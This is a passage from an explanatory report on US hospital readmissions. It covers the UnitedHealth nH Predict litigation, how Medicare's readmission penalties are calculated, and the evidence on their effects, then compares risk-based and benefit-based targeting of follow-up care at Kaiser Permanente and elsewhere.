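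He dismissed the other five claims because they would have required a court to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions were reasonable, which federal Medicare law already regulates. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about care, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards. Either side could therefore win regardless of whether the denials were medically justified.

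On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs had requested. The order covers documents about nH Predict, policies on nursing-home claims since 2017, projected savings from buying naviHealth, and records of how the company evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also identify the members of its AI review board. These records could show whether the 1% goal existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

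Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the model's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That will make it harder for the plaintiffs' experts to check how the model works. They could still compare forecasts with denials if they get both for enough patients. The law firm ArentFox Schiff writes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the documents will remain private, so the public may not see the results.

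The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for insurance that didn't include the individual review they were promised. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs objected in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had known about their theory for more than two years. Elkins allowed the change on September 1.

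The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent other patients. It set December 6, 2027, as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may change, because the court extended one deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the others, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026) for the September hearing.

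## Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions

When an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing home care too soon, the patient may end up back in the hospital, and Medicare may then penalize the hospital. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, Medicare pays hospitals less if too many of their patients return within 30 days.

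The penalties began in October 2012. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the six groups of patients the program covers: those treated for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and those who had coronary bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement. Unplanned readmissions count even if the patient goes to a different hospital or has a different illness. The penalty cuts the hospital's traditional Medicare payments by up to 3% for all patients, not just those in the six groups.

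Medicare is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026 (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). That is about 80% of hospitals, up from 78% a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). The cuts are usually small; before the year began, CMS estimated that they would average 0.48% of the penalized hospitals' payments.

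### How Medicare calculates a penalty

Medicare uses its own readmission model, but for a different purpose from LACE or NYUTron. Those models estimate a patient's risk so that staff can act on it. Medicare's model judges a hospital after its patients have gone home. For each condition, Medicare fits a logistic regression of the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *h* + *x*,

where *p* is a patient's probability of returning, *x* reflects the patient's age and illnesses, and *h* reflects the hospital. A high *h* means that patients return more often than similar patients treated elsewhere. The regression is "hierarchical," which means that it pulls the estimate of *h* for a small hospital toward the average, since a few returns could be bad luck.

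Medicare calculates a hospital's expected readmissions by adding up its patients' probabilities of readmission, using the *h* of an average hospital. It calculates predicted readmissions the same way, but with the hospital's own *h*. The name "predicted" is confusing because this number is an adjusted count of returns that have already happened. The excess readmission ratio is predicted readmissions divided by expected readmissions. A ratio of 1.10 means that the hospital's patients return 10% more often than they would from an average hospital.

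Before fiscal 2019, any ratio above 1 added to the penalty. Medicare now compares each ratio with the median of a group of similar hospitals. eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, the online text of the regulation, gives the rest of the formula. The table applies the formula to an invented hospital whose patients all have traditional Medicare. The hospital treats only two of the six patient groups, which keeps the table short.

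| Two years of data | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 400 | 500 |
| Expected readmissions | 80 | 90 |
| Predicted readmissions | 88 | 85.5 |
| Excess readmission ratio | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Median ratio of similar hospitals | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Amount above the median | 0.08 | 0 |
| Medicare payments for these stays | $4 million | $5 million |
| Payments for excess readmissions | $320,000 | $0 |

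Medicare then multiplies the $320,000 by a "neutrality modifier," which keeps its total savings the same as under the old method. If the modifier is 0.95, the result is $304,000. The hospital received $60 million for all its Medicare stays over the two years, so the cut is 304,000 / 60,000,000, or 0.51%. If Medicare would otherwise pay the hospital $30 million in the penalty year, the hospital loses about $152,000. It gets no bonus for its good pneumonia result, which doesn't offset the heart failure penalty either.

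This formula helps explain why Medicare penalizes so many hospitals. A hospital is penalized if it is above its group's median for even one condition, and about half of each group is above the median for any given condition. If results for the six conditions were independent, only 1 hospital in 64 would avoid a penalty. More do in practice, partly because hospitals that do well or badly on one condition tend to do the same on others, and partly because Medicare ignores any condition for which a hospital has fewer than 25 cases. Even if every hospital cut its readmissions in half, about half would still be above the median for each condition, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of hospitals provide poor care.

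### Why hospitals wanted readmission models

A single readmission can cost a hospital several times what Medicare pays for a stay. In the example, one more predicted readmission for heart failure would raise the ratio by 1/80 and cost the hospital $50,000 (1/80 of $4 million), compared with a payment of $10,000 for one stay. In general, the cost is the payment for a stay divided by the expected readmission rate, so at a 20% rate it is five times the payment. Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* estimates that the penalty is five to six times the average payment.

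The true cost of a readmission is often lower. The model adjusts each hospital's rate toward the average, so one actual readmission adds less than one to the predicted number. A hospital well below the median, or already at the 3% limit, loses nothing more. The penalty also comes later, and each readmission affects two years of penalties because the two-year window moves forward one year at a time.

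The penalties still give many hospitals a reason to pay for follow-up care and to use a model to choose who gets it. Suppose a hospital has 400 heart failure patients, 88 of whom would be readmitted, and a follow-up program that costs $300 per patient prevents one in ten readmissions. Offering it to all 400 would cost $120,000 and prevent about 9 readmissions, at roughly $13,600 each. If a model could find 100 patients with a 40% risk, offering the program only to them would cost $30,000 and prevent 4 readmissions, at $7,500 each. This assumes that the program prevents the same share of readmissions at every level of risk, which researchers have tested at Kaiser Permanente.

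Medicare's penalties affect which prediction model an American hospital would want. Medicare counts unplanned readmissions whether or not anyone could have prevented them, so a hospital that mainly wants to avoid penalties has less reason to choose the HOSPITAL score, which predicts only potentially avoidable readmissions. Researchers were already building models to predict readmission before the first penalty. LACE, for example, came from Canada and dates from 2010.

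### How a readmission rate can fall without better care

Under the regulation, a return to the hospital counts as a readmission only if the patient is formally admitted. A patient who spends a night in a hospital bed "under observation" is officially an outpatient and doesn't count. Patients who are treated by emergency staff and sent home don't count either, nor do those who die before getting back to the hospital. The invented figures below are for 100 heart failure patients in the 30 days after discharge, in two different years.

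| What happened to the patient | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted again | 22 | 18 |
| Kept under observation only | 2 | 5 |
| Treated in the emergency department only | 4 | 4 |
| Died without returning | 7 | 8 |
| None of these | 65 | 65 |

The readmission rate fell from 22% to 18%, but the share of patients who stayed well did not rise. For every 100 patients, there were four fewer readmissions, three more observation stays and one more death. The extra observation stays may be harmless, since observation can be the right care for someone who needs only a day of treatment. But an observation stay and a death lower the readmission rate equally when they replace a readmission.

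Medicare's Excess Days in Acute Care measures also count observation stays and emergency visits. But they belong to a separate program, in which hospitals lose money for failing to report data, not for poor results.

A hospital can also lower its ratio by recording more of its patients' illnesses, which makes them look sicker and raises the number of expected readmissions. This can't explain the whole national decline, though, because raw readmission rates fell too. Between 2006 and 2014, they dropped from 18.9% to 16.0% after heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% after heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% after pneumonia (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*).

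Some researchers suspected that hospitals were discouraging patients from coming back, which would send more of them to other hospitals. About a fifth of Medicare readmissions are to a different hospital. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (Islam, Morshed and colleagues, 2026) analyzed California records from 2010 to 2014 and found no evidence that the program had increased these readmissions. It is the corrected version of a paper that the journal retracted because of a statistical error. The result is plausible because the first hospital takes the penalty wherever the patient goes.

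### Did the penalties increase deaths?

The most serious concern is that hospitals might avoid readmitting patients who need inpatient care. Two large studies published in 2018 examined deaths among traditional Medicare patients and reached opposite conclusions.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays between April 2005 and March 2015. They divided the decade into four 30-month periods: two before Congress passed the program, one between its passage and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They measured how much the death rate in the 30 days after discharge changed from each period to the next. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

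| Condition | Between the two earlier periods | After the program's announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

Heart failure deaths were already rising before the penalties began, but the increase afterward was 0.25 percentage points larger, or about 25 extra deaths for every 10,000 patients who left the hospital alive. For pneumonia, the increase was 0.40 points larger. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted. Hospitals turning sick patients away could explain this, but so could more patients choosing to die at home.

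Khera and colleagues used 9.2 million stays from 2006 to 2014 to calculate monthly death rates, adjusted for patients' illnesses. They then checked whether the trend changed in April 2010 or October 2012. Readmissions began to fall sharply right after the announcement. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. These deaths had started rising in 2007 for heart failure and in 2006 for pneumonia, years before the program.

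The two results for heart failure are closer than they sound. Khera and colleagues estimated that the death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and 0.010 afterward. Over a 30-month period, that faster rise would increase the average death rate by about 15 × 0.006 = 0.09 points, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.23. Wadhera and colleagues found an increase of 0.22 points for the same period, just below the top of that range. Khera and colleagues therefore did not rule out a harmful effect for heart failure, though their best estimate is less than half of Wadhera and colleagues'.

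The pneumonia results conflict. The same calculation gives a fall of about 0.08 points after the announcement (range −0.18 to 0.03), while Wadhera and colleagues found an increase of 0.22 points. Differences in how the teams adjusted for patients' illnesses may partly explain this.

A bigger problem is that both main results count only deaths after discharge. For example, suppose 43 of 1,000 patients die in the hospital and 70 more within 30 days of leaving. A few years later, better treatment keeps 8 of the sickest patients alive long enough to go home, where they die. Now 35 die in the hospital and 78 afterward. The total is still 113, but the death rate after discharge has risen from 7.3% to 8.1%.

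Among heart failure patients, the death rate in the hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% between 2006 and 2014, while the death rate after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The fall was too small to explain all of the rise. Hospitals were also admitting fewer heart failure patients, and those admitted had more recorded illnesses. After adjusting for this, Khera and colleagues found that the total death rate had fallen. Without the adjustment, it rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, so their finding depends on patients having actually been sicker, rather than hospitals just recording more of their illnesses.

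Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in the hospital, and found no significant increase for any condition after the penalties began. They concluded that it was unclear whether the policy had caused the deaths after discharge.

Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes in the same years could have affected the results. Penn LDI gives two examples. Healthier people may have been moving to Medicare Advantage, leaving sicker patients in the data. Medicare's auditors were also challenging short, possibly unnecessary admissions, which gave hospitals a reason to stop admitting milder cases.

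A third study, whose author also wrote the Penn LDI article, compared hospitals that were more and less likely to face penalties. It estimated that likelihood from 2006 and 2007 data, because a hospital with an unlucky year just before the penalties would probably have improved anyway. Counting deaths both in the hospital and afterward, the study found no meaningful effect on deaths among heart failure or pneumonia patients. The 30-day death rate for heart attack patients fell by about 0.45 percentage points, though this was only weakly significant, and the one-year rate fell by 1.3 points.

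Of the three designs, this one best tests whether the penalties caused deaths. But it would miss any harm that affected all hospitals equally, and even hospitals that expected no penalty may have changed how they treated returning patients. Khera and colleagues report that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, also found no link between the program and deaths.

Penn LDI suggests a further test, which is to look at hospitals exempt from the penalties, such as those in Maryland. If deaths rose just as much there, the penalties were probably not the cause. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, an Australian study of heart failure patients, still described the debate as ongoing in 2023. On balance, the evidence doesn't show that the program caused a large number of deaths, but it can't rule out a small increase among heart failure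 patients.

### Hospitals with poorer patients

Medicare's model accounts for age and illness but not for income. Patients who can't afford their medicines or have nobody to help them at home may return more often even after excellent hospital care. Penalties can then take money from safety-net hospitals, which treat many such patients and often have little to spare. If care at these hospitals gets worse as a result, more patients will return and the penalties will grow.

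Adding income to the model could correct for the effects of poverty, but it could also excuse bad care. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients return to an average hospital, while 24 of every 100 return to a hospital whose patients are all poor. Under the current model, the expected number is 20 at both, so the second hospital has a ratio of 1.20. Including income might raise its expected number to 24, which would lower the ratio to 1.00. That is fair if poverty caused the extra four returns. But staff may have caused them by rushing discharges and handing out instructions that patients couldn't read. If hospitals often treat poor patients this way, the expected number will be 24 in that case too. Readmission data alone can't show which explanation is right.

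Congress chose a compromise in the 21st Century Cures Act. Medicare leaves income out of the model, but since fiscal 2019 it has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of poor patients. It divides hospitals into five groups by the proportion of their Medicare patients who also have full Medicaid benefits. In a briefing for hospitals, DataGen (2025) notes that the groups with more of these patients tend to have more lenient benchmarks. In the invented example, the median of 1.02 reduced the heart failure excess from 0.10 to 0.08.

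By fiscal 2026, the average penalty was nearly the same for hospitals with the most patients on both Medicare and Medicaid (0.33%) as for those with the fewest (0.35%), according to CMS figures that Becker's Hospital Review published. The neutrality modifier keeps Medicare's savings about the same as before, so any reduction in penalties for safety-net hospitals comes from larger penalties at other hospitals.

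Comparing hospitals with others that have a similar share of poor patients is fairer to the hospitals, but not necessarily to their patients. A hospital in the poorest group can avoid a penalty despite having a higher readmission ratio than one in the richest group, though the difference remains visible because CMS publishes the ratios. Two hospitals with almost the same share of poor patients can also fall into different groups and face different medians. Medicaid enrollment is an imperfect proxy for poverty, because states have different rules about who qualifies.

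The program's effect on Black patients is also uncertain, but the evidence on heart attacks is encouraging. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared death rates after the penalties began with the rates expected from earlier trends. Deaths fell by 1.65 percentage points more among Black patients than among white patients at the same hospitals. The range around that estimate is wide, from 0.10 to 3.19 points. Readmission trends were similar in the two groups, so fewer readmissions can't explain the difference.

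CMS has dropped a similar protection from Medicare's value-based purchasing program, which adjusts hospital payments for quality. It had planned to give extra points to hospitals that do well while treating many poor patients, but removed those points from fiscal 2026 onward, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025). The comparison groups for readmissions remain because a law requires them.

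### The new rules for 2027 and the addition of sepsis

CMS changes the program through annual payment rules, and a change can take years to affect payments.

| Change | Rule that made it | First affects payments |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage patients count toward the ratios | Fiscal 2026 rule, August 2025 | October 2026 (fiscal 2027) |
| Medicare uses two years of data instead of three | Fiscal 2026 rule, August 2025 | October 2026 (fiscal 2027) |
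| Sepsis readmissions count | Fiscal 2027 rule, July 2026 | October 2029 (fiscal 2030) |

The current penalties are the first to include patients with Medicare Advantage, who are now more than half of all people on Medicare. Including them roughly doubles the number of patients in the calculation, which makes up for using fewer years of data. This year's ratios cover discharges from July 2023 to June 2025. The American Hospital Association (AHA) points out that CMS did not adopt its proposal to include Medicare Advantage payments when calculating excess readmissions. These patients therefore affect a hospital's ratio, but the dollar amounts are still based on traditional Medicare payments.

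The penalties give hospitals a financial stake in the coverage decisions of insurers such as UnitedHealth. If an insurer ends a nursing-home stay early and the patient returns to the hospital within 30 days of the original discharge, the hospital's readmission ratio can rise even if its staff wanted the patient to stay in the nursing home.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will be the seventh condition that counts toward the penalties. Hospitals will get confidential reports on their sepsis results in fiscal 2028 and 2029, before those results affect their penalties. But the first sepsis penalties will be based on discharges from July 2026 to June 2028, so current discharges already count. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary for hospital finance staff, reports that adding sepsis could raise the average penalty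 by about $63,500 per penalized hospital and save Medicare up to $170 million.

Several hospitals and other commenters objected that sepsis is too broad a diagnosis, with no single agreed definition. CMS replied that the measure had undergone rigorous testing and didn't need complete uniformity, but CMS did delay the penalties by a year.

The dispute over deaths also applies to sepsis, because a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. Medicare's value-based purchasing program offers some protection by counting 30-day death rates for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, COPD and bypass surgery. Its measures through fiscal 2032 include one for how hospitals treat sepsis, but no sepsis death rate. From October 2029, a hospital could therefore lose money when a sepsis patient is readmitted, but neither program would count the death of a sepsis patient who died without being readmitted.

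## Choosing patients for follow-up calls at Kaiser Permanente

Medicare's penalties give hospitals a reason to follow up with patients after discharge, but staff have to choose whom to call. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which insures its members and runs its own hospitals, has a follow-up service called the Transitions Program. Kaiser first chose patients for it by their risk of readmission. It later tried choosing them by predicted benefit, or how much the program was expected to lower each patient's risk. Three studies of the program show why choosing by predicted benefit is attractive and how hard it is to prove that it works.

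### How the program works

At 6 a.m. on the day a patient is due to go home, Kaiser's software estimates the chance that the patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Patients with a risk of 25% or more enter the program. Those at 45% or more, and those with nobody to support them, get a more intensive version.

A case manager visits the patient's bedside to explain the program, then phones within 48 hours of discharge to go through the instructions. The case manager also books an early visit to the patient's regular doctor and can bring in a pharmacist or social worker. Calls continue weekly until day 30. In the intensive version, they come every other day during the first week.

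Kaiser introduced the program at its 21 Northern California hospitals between January 2016 and May 2017. It replaced a mix of older follow-up services, so a comparison with earlier years doesn't show how much better or worse the program is than no follow-up.

### The first evaluation

The first study, *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2021), analyzed 1,539,285 hospital stays between June 2010 and December 2018. After the program launched, 80,424 patients qualified for it. The researchers also had risk scores for patients from before the launch, so they could identify who would have qualified then.

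The researchers estimated the program's effect in two ways. The first was a difference-in-differences analysis, the method Hartford used, with patients below the 25% threshold as the comparison group. By this estimate, the program cut readmissions by 2.5 percentage points (range 2.0 to 3.1), or one fewer readmission for every 40 patients who qualified.

The second method, called regression discontinuity, compared patients just above and just below the 25% threshold. A patient with a risk of 26% is much like one with a risk of 24%, but only the first gets the calls. This method found a reduction of 2.7 points. Because the two results agree, they are good evidence that the program worked. If readmissions had been falling faster among high-risk patients for some other reason, that could have biased the first result, but it would not have caused a sudden drop at exactly 25%.

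The program had no measurable effect on deaths overall. Among patients near the threshold, deaths within 30 days of discharge fell by 0.7 percentage points, with a range of 1.4 points to almost zero. These results give no sign that Kaiser reduced readmissions by turning away patients who needed to be admitted.

Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* reports that the initial outreach succeeded for only 35.7% of patients. If nobody else benefited, the readmission rate among the patients staff reached must have fallen by about 7 percentage points, a large effect for a few phone calls. But staff may have reached other patients later, and some may have benefited from the bedside visit alone. Two Kaiser organizations funded the study.

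### Why the riskiest patients may not benefit most

Suppose a case manager has time for only two of these four invented patients.

| Patient | Risk without calls | Risk with calls | Predicted benefit | Rank by risk | Rank by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, advanced cancer and frequent admissions | 60% | 59% | 1 point | 1 | 4 |
| B, heart failure and kidney disease | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 2 | 2 |
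| C, new to blood thinners and unsure of the dose | 22% | 14% | 8 points | 3 | 1 |
| D, recovering from pneumonia | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 4 | 3 |

A case manager who chooses by risk would call A and B. With 100 patients of each type, this would prevent 5 readmissions, while calling B and C would prevent 12. Under Kaiser's original rule, C would get no calls because a 22% risk is below the threshold.

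The second study, *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern in the program's own data. It estimated how much the program changed each patient's risk of readmission. The largest reductions were among patients with a risk of roughly 15% to 35%, and the effect shrank as risk rose further. If the program had prevented the same share of readmissions at every level of risk, the riskiest patients would have gained the most. A preprint of the study, *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, gives more detail.

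The estimates suggested that the program made readmission more likely for some patients who were very ill at discharge. This may not have harmed them. The preprint suggests that case managers may have told patients which symptoms meant they should return to the hospital, and that some of those readmissions were necessary. A model that counts every readmission as a failure could therefore direct calls away from patients who need to be told when to return.

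The researchers then estimated what would happen if Kaiser chose patients by predicted benefit. Under their plans, Kaiser would choose the same share of patients from each risk band to avoid concentrating on one kind of patient.

| Who gets the program | Patients per year | Readmissions prevented per year | Patients treated per readmission prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,210 | 33 |
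| The 10% with the highest predicted benefit in each band | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| The top 20% in each band | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| The top 50% in each band | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

The published summary highlights the last row, in which the number of patients treated per readmission prevented falls from 33 to 23 and the program prevents almost four times as many readmissions. But Kaiser would have to treat about 2.5 times as many patients. The third row is a fairer comparison because the number of patients treated hardly changes, and the estimated number of readmissions prevented still doubles.

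### How to estimate predicted benefit

Kaiser can see whether a patient who got the calls was readmitted, but not whether the same patient would have been readmitted without them. A model has to estimate that by comparing similar patients.

The 2020 study used a causal forest, a version of the random forest that groups patients by how much difference the program made instead of by risk. Within each group, it subtracts the readmission rate of untreated patients from that of treated patients.

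For its later trial, Kaiser used a simpler method. It fitted one logistic regression to patients who had not received the program and another to patients who had, then ran both on each new patient. The calculation is

predicted benefit = *p*₀ − *p*₁,

where *p*₀ is the patient's risk according to the untreated model and *p*₁ is the risk according to the treated model. Kaiser trained both on about 300 days of data on either side of each hospital's launch date. A longer period would have provided more patients but also more time for other aspects of care to change.

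An ordinary risk model needs only past records, but a benefit model also needs data from a program that has already run, with treated and untreated patients who were alike in every way that affects readmission. Random assignment is the best way to get such data. Kaiser had to compare patients from before and after the program's launch, so any other improvement made at the same time could look like a benefit of the calls.

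Subtraction also makes small errors more serious. Suppose the two models give a patient risks of 20% and 16%, for a predicted benefit of 4 points. If the true risk is 18% with or without the program, each model is off by only 2 points, but the patient gains nothing. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted benefits makes this worse, since some of them rank high only because of such errors. The average benefit among the chosen patients will tend to be smaller than predicted.

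Kaiser's biggest difficulty was that patients below the 25% threshold had not routinely received the program. To estimate how much it would help them, the 2020 study had to assume that they would respond like treated patients with similar ages, illnesses and test results. The preprint identifies this as the assumption most likely to fail. The assumption matters a great deal because about four in five of the patients in the proposed plans would come from below the threshold.

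The researchers checked their estimates against a separate analysis. The causal forest estimated that the existing program prevented 1,246 readmissions a year, close to the separate analysis's 1,210. But both figures cover only patients above the threshold, so the comparison doesn't check the estimates for low-risk patients.

### The randomized test

Kaiser then tested the idea on low-risk patients in a trial at 19 hospitals from May to December 2022, reported in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025). The patients had a risk below 25% but a high predicted benefit, and each hospital's cutoff depended on how many patients its staff could call. A computer randomly assigned 4,902 patients to the program and 5,057 to usual care.

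In the program group, 7.7% of patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 8.2% in the usual-care group. That is a relative reduction of 6%, but the plausible range was from a 19% reduction to a 6% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even if the half-point difference is real, staff would have to enroll about 200 patients to prevent one readmission. A simple calculation from the trial's results shows that the number could plausibly be as low as about 64. The 2020 estimates were 23 or fewer. The trial used a different model and left out patients with frequent admissions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the earlier estimates look far too optimistic for these patients.

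Marafino and colleagues describe the reduction as similar in size to the one in the *BMJ* study, which is roughly true in relative terms. The absolute reduction was only a fifth as large because the patients' risk was low to begin with. Absolute reductions determine how many readmissions a case manager can prevent.

The trial may have missed a modest benefit. Kaiser designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction, but with readmission rates of around 8%, the chance was only about one in three. Some patients in the program group also declined the calls, and case managers turned away others, such as those who already had nurses visiting at home. Among patients likely to enroll, the readmission rates were 7.3% and 7.7%, nearly the same gap as before.

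The trial also did not test whether choosing patients by predicted benefit works better than choosing them by predicted risk, because everyone in it had a high predicted benefit. It tested only whether the program helps such patients. Kaiser could have tested the benefit score by also randomly assigning some patients with a low predicted benefit and checking whether the program helped them less.

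### Why the before-and-after figures looked better

Kaiser also compared readmissions among eligible patients with the number its risk model predicted. The ratio was 0.97 from March 2019 to April 2022, before the trial. It fell to 0.79 during the trial and was 0.81 in the following six months, when Kaiser offered the program to every eligible patient. Unlike the trial's main result, this drop was statistically significant, and the paper presents it as a sign that the program may have had a lasting effect.

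The trial gives a strong reason to doubt that. About half of its patients got usual care, and they returned almost as rarely as patients in the program. The usual-care group's ratio must have been about 0.81 if the 0.79 covers both groups, or 0.84 if it covers only the program group. Either way, most of the drop from 0.97 also happened among patients assigned to usual care. And when Kaiser extended the program to everyone, the ratio didn't fall further.

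Something else must explain most of the drop. The earlier period included the first two years of the pandemic, so the mix of patients may have changed, or the risk model may have begun to overestimate risk. The before-and-after figures therefore add very little to the evidence for the program.

Kaiser's records contain another misleading comparison. Before the trial, case managers picked some low-risk patients for the program by hand. Of those chosen, 12.5% died or were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of the others, and a gap remained after adjustment for differences in the records. The case managers probably chose people they were worried about for reasons that the records didn't capture, and the calls are unlikely to have made patients worse.

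### Trials in patients at high risk

If high-risk patients benefit less, programs aimed at them should often disappoint, and several have. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial called TARGET-READ at four Swiss hospitals. It enrolled 1,386 patients who scored 4 or more on a simplified version of the HOSPITAL index. For each patient in the intervention group, nurses checked the patient's medicines, taught the patient about their illnesses for 15 minutes, planned a doctor's visit, and phoned about 3 and 14 days after discharge.

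Within 30 days, 21% of these patients had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of those who got usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a 2.5-point reduction to a 5.9-point increase. The Swiss result is barely compatible with the benefit Kaiser found in its high-risk patients. It can't show whether lower-risk patients would have done better, because the trial didn't include any.

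More patients died in the intervention group (4.6% against 2.6%), which Donzé and colleagues found hard to explain. The intervention group happened to include more nursing-home residents, and the difference disappeared when the team left them out. Chance is a plausible explanation, but the result shows why even trials of phone calls should count deaths.

*Transitional care for the highest risk patients* describes a trial in Singapore of 840 patients with a LACE score of at least 10 and two or more recent unplanned readmissions. Follow-up by a team of specialists made patients more satisfied but did not significantly reduce readmissions. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) examined a program run outside a trial by Kaiser's sister organization in Southern California. The study covered 26,128 patients and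 found no link between the program as a whole and lower readmission rates.

### Heart failure care in San Francisco

Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, a safety-net hospital, reported better results while still giving priority to the patients at highest risk. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) describes its effort to reduce readmissions for heart failure, which accounted for more than 40% of its unplanned readmissions. Heart failure patients who also used methamphetamine were at the greatest risk.

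The hospital built a checklist into its electronic health record to standardize treatment for every heart failure patient. It also used a readmission model from Epic to find the patients at highest risk. A team that included specialists in heart disease, addiction, palliative care and social medicine met monthly to plan these patients' care. The program dealt with problems that phone calls could not have solved.

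Readmissions after heart failure stays fell from 27.9% to 23.9%. Before the program, Black patients had significantly higher odds of readmission than other patients, but by 2022 the difference was gone. The risk of death also fell by 18%, with a range of 1% to 32%. The hospital met its readmission targets from 2018 to 2023, which kept it from losing $7.2 million in funding. The software cost $1 million to develop, not including the cost of running the program.

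The model probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Its AUROC was 0.72, and about four in five of the patients it flagged did not return. The hospital's team says it can't separate the model's effect from that of the standardized care. Every heart failure patient was supposed to get that care, so it may have done more than the model to narrow the racial gap.

Some of the improvement may also have been luck. The hospital started with the highest readmission rate among similar California hospitals, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average on its own. Readmissions fell faster than at five other safety-net hospitals, but those hospitals had started from lower rates, so the comparison can't fully rule out luck.

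### Outreach to Medicaid patients

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two ways of choosing patients. It covers 9,266 Medicaid patients at the Providence health system's clinics in Washington State in 2024. Waymark, a care management company, offered them help with medicines, appointments, food and housing to prevent emergency visits and hospital stays in general, not just readmissions.

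All the patients were in the top 30% by predicted risk. One group of clinics continued to rank them by risk, while the other switched to predicted benefit. The staff who contacted patients didn't know which method had produced their lists. Among patients with both scores, only 20.4% of those in the top third by one ranking were also in the top third by the other. The benefit ranking favored people whose illnesses were newer, whose insurers had refused to pay for a medicine, or who had recently lost reliable access to food.

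After the switch, the benefit-based clinics had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the 188 expected, a drop of almost half. That is a surprisingly large drop for a change in the order of a list, especially since staff engaged only 31% of patients.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Engaged patients had 208 fewer visits per 1,000. If only those patients benefited, the reduction across the whole group should have been about 31% of 208, or 64. The remaining 28 visits would have to come from patients who had no documented meeting or call with the service. Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch instead of assigning them at random, so the clinics may have differed in some other way.

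Sheth and colleagues also have a financial interest in the result. All but one work for Waymark and receive stock options, and the company earns money when its services reduce hospital and emergency visits. They disclose this and have published the model's code, but an independent randomized trial would be much more convincing.

The study reports similar benefits across racial groups. Its best estimates were 106 fewer visits per 1,000 for white patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 65 for Black patients, but the ranges were wide enough that the true effects could be equal or quite different. Predicted benefit also depends on what a program offers. A homeless patient without a phone would gain little from Kaiser's calls, so a model that predicts benefit would rank that patient low, even if a team like the one in San Francisco could help.

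## Racial and income bias in readmission scores in Maryland and Florida

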